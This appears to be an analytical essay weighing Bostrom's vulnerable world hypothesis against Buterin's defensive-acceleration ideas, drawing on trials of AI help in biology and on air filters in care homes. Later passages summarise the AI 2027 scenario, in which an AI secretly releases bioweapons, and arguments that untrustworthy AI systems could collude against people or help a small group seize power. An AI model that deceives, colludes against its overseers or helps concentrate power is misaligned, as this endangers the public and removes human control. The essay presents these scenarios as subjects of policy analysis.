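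Bostrom suggests that it might be prudent to start by tracking key biological materials and equipment, monitoring scientists inside laboratories, checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers more strictly, and improving air filters and outbreak detection. Someone who rejects the Panopticon outright could support most of these measures, and a follower of d/acc could support the filters without reservation. But Bostrom warns that such partial measures cover only some of the possible scenarios and may protect people only for a while.

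### Whether such a technology is coming

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with means such as germs, planes and hacking, though many people in the technology world say they can. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg looked at an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. It rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

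This is good evidence against the view that the danger is already growing steadily. It is weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, because in the easy-nukes thought experiment, a chart of destructive power would also have looked reassuring in 1932. Anyone who expects a sudden jump has to estimate its probability without a trend, and thought experiments are not much help with that.

AI could produce the missing trend if it gave novices the skills of trained biologists. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this in a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no AI models. The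 other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) turned off. Nobody gave either group a protocol or told them which materials to choose.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, cloning DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but this fell just short of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about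 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences for the cloning task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So AI models from mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Developers have since released much more capable models, which may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. The five people who succeeded without AI had no laboratory training except in safety. But they did have a laboratory full of supplies, which a lone attacker would have to find, and a virus that could start a pandemic would presumably be much harder to make.

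In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor because it treats invention as random. He argues that engineers develop each technology in steps they can explain, usually from technologies that already exist. He proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance so that people can identify the catastrophic ones, the urn's black balls, and avoid developing them. He expects critics to call this too complex, and replies that many things experts called impossible became routine within decades.

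Even an incomplete map of this kind would be useful. But it would also show the apocalyptic residual where to look, and Bostrom notes that assessing risks can itself create dangerous information. Keeping every laboratory in the world away from the marked areas would again require some form of global governance.

### Who would use it

The estimate of one person in a million is a guess and may be far too high. Most terrorists want something, such as territory or the release of prisoners, so a government can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer and may be less competent. People also seldom use the existing means of killing on a very large scale, perhaps because such attacks are harder than they look or because existing precautions work better than people think.

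Bostrom answers that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and would likely have used them. He argues that in a large enough population, some fraction of people will choose almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating, especially after a first attack has given people the idea. For a pathogen that spreads by itself, the exact fraction matters less than one might expect. Even if it were one in a hundred million, there would be 82 would-be attackers worldwide, and the police could miss only about one attempt in 8,000.

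Ćirković argues that the membership of the residual can change. He suggests that totalitarianism has radicalized a significant fraction of its members, which he calls the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Surveillance that gradually turned into totalitarianism could therefore create more of the people it was meant to catch. Ćirković would rather resist totalitarian movements and try to deradicalize the people they have damaged.

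A novel is weak evidence for this, although the mechanism is believable. Bostrom had estimated that halving the residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker, a hundred or ten thousand, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers then helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. By the same reasoning, a police state that doubled the residual would raise the risk by a similarly small amount, which makes Ćirković's fear less serious.

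### Whether every other defense would fail

Vaccines, protective masks or improvements to the human immune system might stop an engineered pandemic without any surveillance. Bostrom could accept this, because in his terms a vulnerability closes once people can afford protection that keeps the damage acceptable. A pathogen that cheap vaccines could defeat would not be a black ball for a world that had them. But this makes his conclusion true almost by definition. A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology that devastates civilization unless somebody stops the people who would use it, so the remedy is to stop them. The real disagreement is over whether any such technology exists, and whether hardening society against attack could work well enough and soon enough to close the vulnerability.

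The argument also leaves out how well imperfect defenses can work together. Suppose that only one in a hundred of the 8,200 would-be attackers has the necessary skill, that controls on materials stop nine in ten of those, and that filters and vaccines contain nine in ten of the remaining attacks. On average, fewer than one attack would then cause devastation, even if the police did nothing. For a 99 percent chance of safety, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 80, which a good security service might conceivably achieve.

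This multiplication works only if the defenses fail independently. A weapon that needed no special skill or materials and also got past every vaccine would defeat all of them at once, and this is the case Bostrom has in mind. Partial measures can't stop such a weapon, but they make it less likely that any given new weapon will be of this kind.

### Whether policing would be enough

Stopping all but one attempt in 800,000 may be beyond any police force. Bostrom says success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from things people are allowed to do. Software could probably learn to recognize someone wiring a battery to a metal plate between two sheets of glass. It would have more trouble with a biologist, because growing a deadly virus looks much like growing a harmless one. The officers would be a problem too,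 because if one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, monitoring stations with ten million employees would employ about ten of them.

The system would also have to cover nearly everyone. A country of 82 million people that refused to take part would contain about 82 would-be attackers, and perfect policing everywhere else would not stop them. If only the police stood in an attacker's way, a 99 percent chance of safety would require that no more than about 10,000 people in the world go unwatched. Bostrom therefore says that even a well-run country that declined because its constitution protects privacy would be a delinquent member of the international community, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates.

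Bostrom is not optimistic that states would agree to central oversight. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He adds that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, a dominant superpower could instead impose oversight on everyone else. Many people would regard that as a catastrophe in itself.

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) weighs the costs and benefits of surveillance by relaxing assumptions one at a time, and concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance isn't currently a good idea. The assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If each state runs its own system, some will do it badly and some will use it against peaceful protesters. If a world body runs all of it, coverage improves, but anyone who captures that body controls the whole system. If the system works less well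 than people believe, they may neglect vaccines and other defenses they would otherwise have prepared.

Even perfect policing would not prevent some disasters. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, describes a collapse that nobody intends. New technologies depend on older ones, and competition pushes companies to cut spare capacity. If a system needs all of its parts to work, and part *i* fails independently with probability *Fᵢ*, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *Fᵢ*). With a hundred parts that each have a 1 percent chance of failing, that probability is 63 percent. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigments from the same factory. Manheim hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost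 certain.

The hypothesis needs several uncertain assumptions, including that failures are hard to foresee and rare enough that people keep building more complicated systems. Manheim also points out that engineers have deliberately designed computer networks to be resilient. He agrees with Bostrom that global governance could reduce the danger, but he thinks preventive policing would not, and he would put the effort into technologies that make society more resilient. A worldwide network of tags, data centers and monitoring stations might even add to the fragility, because everyone's safety would depend on one more complicated system.

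On Overcoming Bias, Hanson's broader objection is to Bostrom's method. Bostrom offers little more than a short list of the downsides of surveillance and global governance, on the grounds that people already know them well. Hanson replies that anyone who searches the far future for new arguments for more governance should search just as hard for new arguments against it. He cites the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law", and doubts that people can sensibly weigh an extreme but unlikely scenario that calls for more governance against an equally extreme one that calls for less. Bostrom gives an example of each. A black ball could devastate civilization, and a world government with a pernicious ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He doesn't assign a probability to either.

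## Whether distributed defenses can stop catastrophic attacks

Buterin argues, in reply to Bostrom, that people can make the world less vulnerable. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he complains that discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis often assume the only solution is a dominant power that watches everyone. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". If clean indoor air keeps a virus from spreading, it matters much less who has the virus, and a government loses its main security reason for monitoring everyone who might have it.

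Buterin doesn't set this argument out in steps, but it needs four premises:

- Every major threat has a defense.
- The defense is ready before the attack, or soon enough afterwards to limit the damage.
- It is cheap enough to spread without a government ordering people to use it.
- It works even if many people never use it.

The last premise matters because a state can compel people to take a vaccine, whereas people can refuse a distributed defense.

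### A pandemic in 2042

Near the start of *d/acc*, Buterin tells a story about a pandemic in 2042. Scientists have just sequenced a new virus, and people can already download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it from a single breath. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. At first most people just rely on the air filters already running in most buildings. But 60 percent follow a simple protocol of putting on a mask if the tester beeps and staying home if they test positive. Two months later the pandemic is over, although twenty years earlier the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

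An outbreak grows if its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1. Buterin gives no reproduction number for his virus, so the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose the number starts at 3 and filtering halves it to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then take steps that cut their transmission by 60 percent, the number falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks. If only 50 percent do so, the number is 1.05, and the outbreak grows.

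| Share of people who take the steps | No filtering | Filtering cuts transmission by a quarter | Filtering cuts transmission by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 2.10 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 1.92 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The defense needs 56 percent uptake with good filtering and 93 percent with filtering half as effective. Without any filtering, the outbreak would grow even if everyone cooperated. The defense therefore depends on people having installed filters before anyone had heard of the virus.

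An outbreak with a reproduction number of 0.96 also shrinks rather slowly. If five days pass between one infection and the next, new infections take almost three months to halve, and 1,000 cases lead to about 24,000 more before the outbreak dies out. For new infections to fall from 1,000 to one in two months, the reproduction number would have to be about 0.56. Masks could help by protecting their wearers too. If precautions also cut the chance of catching the virus by 60 percent for people who take them, the number at 60 percent uptake would be 0.74. But people who refuse precautions often spend time with each other. In a group where everyone refused and mixed only with each other, the number would stay at 1.5, whatever the national average.

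In his 80,000 Hours interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin also imagined a much worse virus, one that kills 45 percent of the people it infects and has a reproduction number of 18, about the top of the usual range for measles. In 2025 he estimated that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to quarantine could cut it by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the respiratory immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, bringing the reproduction number down to exactly 1. If only 60 percent of infected people quarantined, however, the factor of 3 would shrink to about 1.7, and the plague would still spread, with a reproduction number of 1.8.

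Buterin thinks all of these factors could in principle be much larger. Under his current estimates, voluntary adoption leaves plenty of room for error against a virus like the one in the illustration, but none against his worst case.

### When one gap is enough

How much harm a refusal does depends on how people's efforts combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) distinguished three rules for goods that a whole community shares. The community gets the total of all contributions under the summation rule, only the smallest under the weakest-link rule, and only the largest under the best-shot rule. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied these rules to computer security and illustrated them with city walls. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders, or on its height at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, perhaps only the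 highest one matters.

The protection from air filtration depends roughly on the sum of everyone's efforts. A café without a filter causes some extra infections, but it doesn't undo the work of the filter next door. However, people leave the work to others. In Varian's simplest model, only the person who gains most relative to the cost contributes, and he contributes too little because he ignores the benefit to everyone else.

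Developing a vaccine is closer to a best-shot effort, because one good vaccine is enough even if other attempts fail. Getting people vaccinated is again a summed effort. Hirshleifer showed that the best-shot rule makes undersupply worse. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* confirmed that free riding is greatest under this rule and least under the weakest-link rule. In practice, though, one generous funder can solve a best-shot problem, which is easier than persuading a million people to act.

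Software patching combines all three cases. One programmer can write a patch for everybody, as in the best-shot case. Against a worm that jumps from computer to computer, each installed patch slows the spread a little, so the efforts add up. Inside a company's network, though, a single unpatched server may let an intruder reach everything else, as in the weakest-link case. Varian found that when people differ in how burdensome they find the effort, adding more people makes summed-effort systems more reliable and weakest-link systems less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds security very burdensome.

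Buterin proposes making the owners of hacked machines pay for the damage. Varian shows that such strict liability can produce the right amount of effort in a summed-effort system if it falls on whoever can prevent failure most cheaply. In a weakest-link system, strict liability is generally not enough, and courts have to set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it. Even a distributed defense may therefore need a central body to set that standard.

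The hardest case is a self-spreading agent such as an engineered virus. Filters, masks and vaccines all act after its release. Preventing release is a weakest-link problem, since every laboratory and every person able to make the virus must refrain from releasing it.

Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. He imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on his own land, and the sea floods everyone if the weakest dike breaks. Citizens have little reason to shirk, because their own houses would flood too. Hirshleifer thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behavior.

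But everyone on Anarchia wants to stay dry, so each citizen has a reason to build a dike. A citizen from Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would want the flood, and no appeal to self-interest would get him to build one. Varian's model of attackers supports the same conclusion. The attacker gives up if his costs are higher relative to what he hopes to gain than the defender's are relative to what she would lose. If his relative costs are lower, she has to defend with everything she has. Someone willing to die to cause devastation values it very highly, so the cost of an attack is likely to be small relative to what he hopes to gain.

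Voluntary effort therefore can't reliably prevent every release. Distributed defenses have to work well enough after a release, when efforts add up and one refusal to help does little damage.

### What filters and lamps have achieved so far

Air filters work very well in the laboratory. One manufacturer showed that its filter removed more than 99 percent of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes, but the evidence from occupied buildings is weaker.

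*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in 91 English care homes, each of which took part for one winter. About half of the homes got up to five portable filters for communal rooms and one for each participating resident's bedroom, up to a maximum of 16. The other homes carried on as usual. The 1,158 participating residents averaged 0.99 respiratory infections per winter in the homes with filters and 1.04 in the others. After adjusting for differences between the homes, Hay and colleagues estimated that filters multiplied the infection rate by 0.92, with a plausible range of 0.64 to 1.33, so the filters may have prevented about a third of infections or none.

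The air purifiers were small, and the researchers ran them on the quietest setting in bedrooms to limit noise and drafts. That setting cleaned 60 cubic meters of air an hour, which would be two air changes an hour in a 30-cubic-meter bedroom. In CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech independently estimated one or two changes an hour in the trial's rooms, whereas the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five. Hay and colleagues described compliance as very high, but they counted a filter as in use if it was running at 20 percent or more of the checks. One resident urinated into his filter, and others switched theirs off or moved them.

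Allen summed up the trial as showing that "a small HEPA filter that's turned off doesn't work". This is a little unfair, because any defense that spreads voluntarily will end up in buildings where people dislike noise and forget to turn devices on. The trial provides little evidence about what powerful filters could do, but a good deal about what happens when busy staff run small ones.

Ultraviolet lamps have given similarly modest results. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, ran a randomized trial of lamps that disinfect the air near the ceiling. According to ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025), each zone of a facility had 3.81 infections per six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off. This difference of about 9 percent is not clear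 evidence of an effect. A secondary analysis that pooled all the cycles found 0.32 fewer infections a week. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026), in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*, emphasize a significant reduction in cumulative incidence. This is encouraging, though an analysis chosen afterward deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

Far-UVC light, at a wavelength of 222 nanometers, barely penetrates skin, so lamps can shine it directly into occupied rooms. In principle it could clean the air between two people talking, which a ceiling lamp can't do. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tried it for six months in a non-randomized study of 12 Danish care facilities with 635 residents. Ten facilities continued with usual care, one had lamps in its common rooms,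 and one had them in residents' rooms as well. Because each lamp group had only one facility, the study can't separate the effect of the lamps from other differences between the facilities. One of the study's listed affiliations is UV Medico, a lamp company.

None of this comes near the fourfold reduction that Buterin expects from better air. But such a reduction would be hard to find in care homes, because staff and visitors bring in infections they caught elsewhere, and carers lean close to residents to wash and feed them, where a filter across the room does little. If every shop, bus and school had clean air, fewer infections would reach the home, so trials in individual homes could understate what widespread adoption would achieve. The trials do measure roughly the benefit that a manager can expect from buying filters for her own care home, which looks small.

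If a filter costs $300, the trial's maximum of 21 per home would cost $6,300, plus electricity and replacement parts. Reaching five air changes an hour would take more machines or noisier settings. Despite the moderate cost, only 5 of the 91 homes already used air filters when they joined. The true share may be somewhat higher, because Hay and colleagues excluded homes that refused to remove their filters.

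In 2024, Buterin told 80,000 Hours that everyone agrees in theory that every room should have a filter or ultraviolet lamp, yet hardly anyone is making it happen. He thought that many useful measures needed "zero authoritarianism" and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most. That is less than half a percent of the yearly cost of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. At about 60 cents for each person on Earth, it might pay for better lamps and larger trials, but not for installing lamps in the world's buildings.

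### Weapons that cost less than any defense

Airborne viruses are a relatively favorable case for d/acc, because one filter works against many of them. However, the forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that d/acc fails because defenders would have to withstand every cheap weapon that advanced AI could design. A weapon is offense-dominant if defending against it is impossible or vastly more expensive than using it. Better algorithms keep lowering the cost of training powerful AI, so more and more people could eventually design such weapons, and one of those people would use one.

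The more kinds of weapons AI can design, the less likely it is that distributed defenses can stop them all. Suppose AI could design ten different weapons, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of having a defense that ordinary people could adopt. The chance that all ten had such a defense would be about 35 percent.

The post also claims that spending on defense must grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while attackers' spending grows only linearly. Its examples are an attacker who releases two pandemics at once, and a state that gets around missile interceptors by sending a bomb in a shipping container to a dock near Washington. These examples show that defense can be expensive, but not that its cost grows exponentially. The same air filters would work against two airborne pandemics, even if each required its own vaccine.

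Mirror life, a more serious example, would consist of organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody has made one, but some biologists fear that mirror bacteria could evade immune systems and spread through the environment. According to the post, plans that rely on outbreak monitoring and antibiotics would fail completely against them. Filters would not protect anyone from bacteria in soil or food.

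Buterin concedes that his arguments about disease don't cover mirror life or mosquito-sized killer drones, but he argues that neither could wipe people out suddenly and that how to defend against them by similar means is intuitively clearer. This may be true of drones, which other drones could shoot down. But he describes no such defense against mirror life, and even a slow catastrophe can meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

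Buterin has also argued that an attacker's advantage in one field need not be fatal, since strong defenses in other fields can compensate. Cannons defeated castles, but it isn't obvious that war as a whole now favors the attacker more than it did a thousand years ago. Defenses in other fields help against an attacker who wants to conquer something, because he has to succeed in several fields, but they do little against someone who only wants to kill, since secure computers don't stop a biological virus.

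The post concludes that some central authority must get the most powerful AI first and keep dangerous capabilities away from everyone else. It predicts that the American and Chinese governments will take over the leading laboratories and jointly enforce limits, much as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other people could still use AI, for example to develop medicines, but only versions that refuse to help with weapons. According to the post, most people would probably live well even under a few unaccountable rulers, who could make everyone comfortable while giving up little themselves. A commenter replied that many people's urge to dominate others is stronger than their altruism.

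### Whether defenders would keep up

Open AI models give attackers the same tools as defenders. Researchers have built a proof-of-concept computer worm that runs an openly available language model on the machines it infects, so no supplier can cut off its access. Buterin still considers hostility to open models risky, because he thinks defense is unrealistic when one party gets so far ahead that nobody else can keep up. He doesn't conclude, however, that releasing the most advanced AI openly justifies speeding up its development.

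Buterin expects software defenders to win in the end. If only an attacker has a superhuman bug-finding AI, the attacker will find many flaws, but if everyone has one, developers can find the flaws before they release the program. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which heavy spending by both sides eventually helps the defender. Buterin's own evidence for the forecast is weak, since it is a trend line for bugs per thousand lines of code that an AI research tool compiled.

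Equal access to AI may help defenders less in biology. An attacker with a finished pathogen can release it the same day, while defenders who have designed a better germicidal lamp still have to manufacture it and install it in millions of rooms. This is another reason to install general protections such as filters early.

Buterin wrote his 2025 essay in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI system with goals of its own secretly infects most of humanity with a dozen biological weapons in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI nearly godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. If that AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-best AI can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. He adds that an AI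 already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of failing even partially.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that making potential victims harder to attack is better when possible, but thinks it sometimes isn't possible. Societies catch murderers, for example, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He expects the same problem with superintelligence, and argues that the most powerful AI systems have to be trustworthy because weaker ones could not contain them. He fears that a leader six months ahead could find an attack that the others had not thought of, or sabotage their defenses.

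In the comments, Tom Davidson sided with Buterin. A six-month delay seemed tolerable to him because building physical infrastructure takes years, and so would an AI takeover. He saw this as a reason not to merge the leading AI projects. Lukas Finnveden answered that several untrustworthy systems might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Having many AI developers therefore helps only if at least one of them builds a system that will defend people.

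Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, doubted that defenses would arrive in time. He asked why, if defensive AI always keeps ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before such cases appeared. He pointed out that even Covid had not led governments to shut down risky virus research, let alone invest heavily in advance protection. That is a fair description of pandemic preparation, as the slow spread of air filters suggests. Defenders do better in computer security, where companies often patch flaws before anyone exploits them.

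Buterin expects that whatever AI can do on a supercomputer, it will probably be able to do on a laptop five years later. If so, governments could restrict AI at first by watching a few large data centers, but would eventually have to watch ordinary computers, which is much closer to the Panopticon. The post on offense-dominant weapons also says that enforcement gets harder as costs fall, and concludes that governments should seize control early. Buterin would instead use a temporary slowdown to build defenses.

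Distributed defenses work only against threats for which a defense is possible. If there is no defense against mirror life, more time to protect people would not help, and someone would have to prevent every laboratory from making it. As long as making it takes rare skills and equipment, governments could do this by supervising a small number of laboratories, without monitoring everyone else.

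## The risk that the protector becomes the threat

Where no distributed defense exists, people have to weigh the attack they fear against what a central defender might do to them. A central defense can cause harm in four ways. Its controller can make an honest mistake that affects everyone at once, officials can gradually find new uses for it, someone with other aims can take it over, or whoever controls it can use it to stay in power permanently. The first two can happen even when everyone in government is honest, while the last two require someone who wants power.

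### Error, function creep, capture and entrenchment

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the software its customers use to keep intruders out. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and although CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, technicians had to repair many machines by hand. No attacker was involved, and the machines failed together because they had all received the same update from one company.

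A central body can be more dangerous in this way than local ones even if it is no more likely to make mistakes. Suppose a hundred health authorities each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging how a disease spreads. If they decide separately, about ten will get it wrong, and the other ninety will give those ten a reason to think again. If they all follow one central authority that also has a 10 percent chance of error, the average number of mistaken authorities is still ten, but there is a 10 percent chance that all hundred are wrong and have nobody to compare themselves with. But a central authority can hire better experts. If that cut its chance of error to 2 percent, it would do less harm on average, and many people would reasonably prefer it.

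Preventive policing can jail innocent people. Bostrom considers a policy of locking up anyone who, according to some unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require remarkably accurate software. If 8,200 of the world's 8.2 billion people were would-be attackers, software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 would flag 8.2 million of them, or a thousand for every plotter. To reduce that to a hundred for every plotter, the software could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000.

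Function creep, the use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it, happens because most of the expense is in building the system. Once a contact log exists, using it for something else costs almost nothing, and each new use can look reasonable by itself. Ministers do not want to explain why detectives could not search the log for a murderer, and police did obtain contact-tracing data during the Covid pandemic. The United States introduced Social Security numbers in 1936 to keep track of workers' earnings. For about 25 years the cards carried a notice that they were not for identification, but banks, universities and the tax authorities adopted the number anyway because everybody already had one, and it became a national identity number without a vote to create one.

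Capture happens when people take over a protective system and use it for their own ends. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands had an unusually thorough population register that recorded people's religion. The register held the kind of information that a contact log would hold, though it wasn't a defense. After invading in 1940, the Germans used it to find Jews. They killed about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter of those in France. Historians cite the register as one of several reasons for the difference. In March 1943 resistance members set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but most of the records survived.

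The officials who kept the register had meant no harm, and good intentions would not prevent the misuse of a surveillance system either. Bostrom quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez about cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. The police might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and a later government could ignore the rule and use them.

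Capture can be temporary, because a party that abuses the contact log may still lose the next election. It becomes entrenched if it uses the log to find and stop the people who would beat it. *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem for people choosing careers, explains why AI could make entrenchment last longer than any past tyranny. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting. A government run by AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after his death. A regime that ruled the whole world would also have no foreign enemies.

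Foreign enemies can stop a government from killing its own people. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, until a Vietnamese invasion drove them from power. That share is well above the 15 percent that Bostrom counts as devastation. So a captured world government could match the disaster it was supposed to prevent, even if it lasted only four years.

### Buterin's Covid examples

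In *d/acc*, Buterin writes that in centralized defense "the center is often itself the source of risk", and gives three examples from the Covid pandemic. Research funded by several major governments may have caused the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease is airborne. Compulsory social distancing and vaccine mandates led to a political backlash that may last for decades.

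The origin of the virus is disputed. In June 2025 a WHO scientific advisory group concluded that the available evidence favored a natural spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it requested. American intelligence agencies are split, and most hold their view with low confidence. Buterin's "may" is therefore fair, but he specifically blames gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a virus more transmissible or more harmful. The usual laboratory theory also includes the possibility that a laboratory leaked an unmodified virus collected from bats.

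Even if Buterin is right about the origin, the example would support only part of his claim. Scientists defended such research as a way to prepare for pandemics, so an accident would mean the protectors caused the harm. But many governments and laboratories did this work, with no single body in charge. Spreading it over more independent laboratories would probably have led to more accidents.

His example about airborne transmission holds up much better. On 28 March 2020 the WHO said on social media that it was a "fact" that Covid was not airborne. In July, after 239 scientists signed an appeal to take airborne spread seriously, the WHO said it could not rule this out in crowded and poorly ventilated rooms. Its public guidance described infection by inhaled particles more clearly in April 2021 and used the word "airborne" that December. "For years" is a slight exaggeration, since the WHO took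 about 21 months to use the word there and had described this kind of spread earlier. But in the meantime many institutions cleaned surfaces when they could have been opening windows.

The WHO could not compel anyone to agree with it, and by March 2020 Japan was already telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact, which was good advice against an airborne disease. This supports Buterin's case for several independent authorities. But the WHO's mistake came from a view that infection-control specialists held in many countries, and the American health authorities were also slow to change their guidance. Legally independent authorities can still make the same mistake if they learned from the same textbooks.

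Vaccine mandates are the hardest example to judge. They raised vaccination in at least some countries. When France announced in July 2021 that people would need a health pass to enter cafés, nearly a million people booked a vaccination within a day. There was also a backlash. In the United States, the share of children starting kindergarten with their measles vaccinations fell from about 95 percent before the pandemic to about 92.5 percent in the 2024–25 school year. But missed appointments, misinformation and party politics probably contributed, and nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the mandates. Many American mandates also came from states, cities and employers, so the coercion was mostly decentralized.

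Of the three, only the WHO's record is solid evidence for Buterin, and it is evidence of error. None of his Covid examples involves capture. He makes a better point later in the essay, where he says that militaries are the most likely culprits in an AI catastrophe and that a government's safety rules will by default exempt its own military. The history of biological weapons supports this. In 1975 the Soviet Union ratified the treaty that bans them, but it secretly kept making them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. A Soviet agency charged with preventing biological attacks would not have monitored the people who were preparing one.

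We can't tell from a few bad cases how often the center is the source of risk. The WHO, which was wrong about Covid, also coordinated the campaign that eradicated smallpox.

### Why AI could make capture easier

In August 1991, senior officials tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The plotters included the defense minister and the head of the KGB. Bostrom notes that at one point they held all three briefcases that controlled the country's nuclear weapons. The coup nevertheless collapsed within three days, in large part because officers refused to storm the Russian parliament.

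*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, describes two ways police and soldiers restrain a government. They can refuse particular orders, and if the government does too much harm to the people they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. AI would weaken both checks by doing the work of the people who might refuse. It might also let a state predict protests and shut them down before they put any pressure on it.

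Human refusal has never been a reliable check on rulers. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order. Still, rulers have had to allow for the possibility that people would refuse their orders.

Plotters, like rulers, depend on other people. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies use internally before release, traditional coups require many conspirators, but a small group with very advanced AI might not need them. One scenario in the paper involves an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to the company's newest system and gradually use it to gather power. By contrast, 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. The leaders of a project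 that large have to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable.

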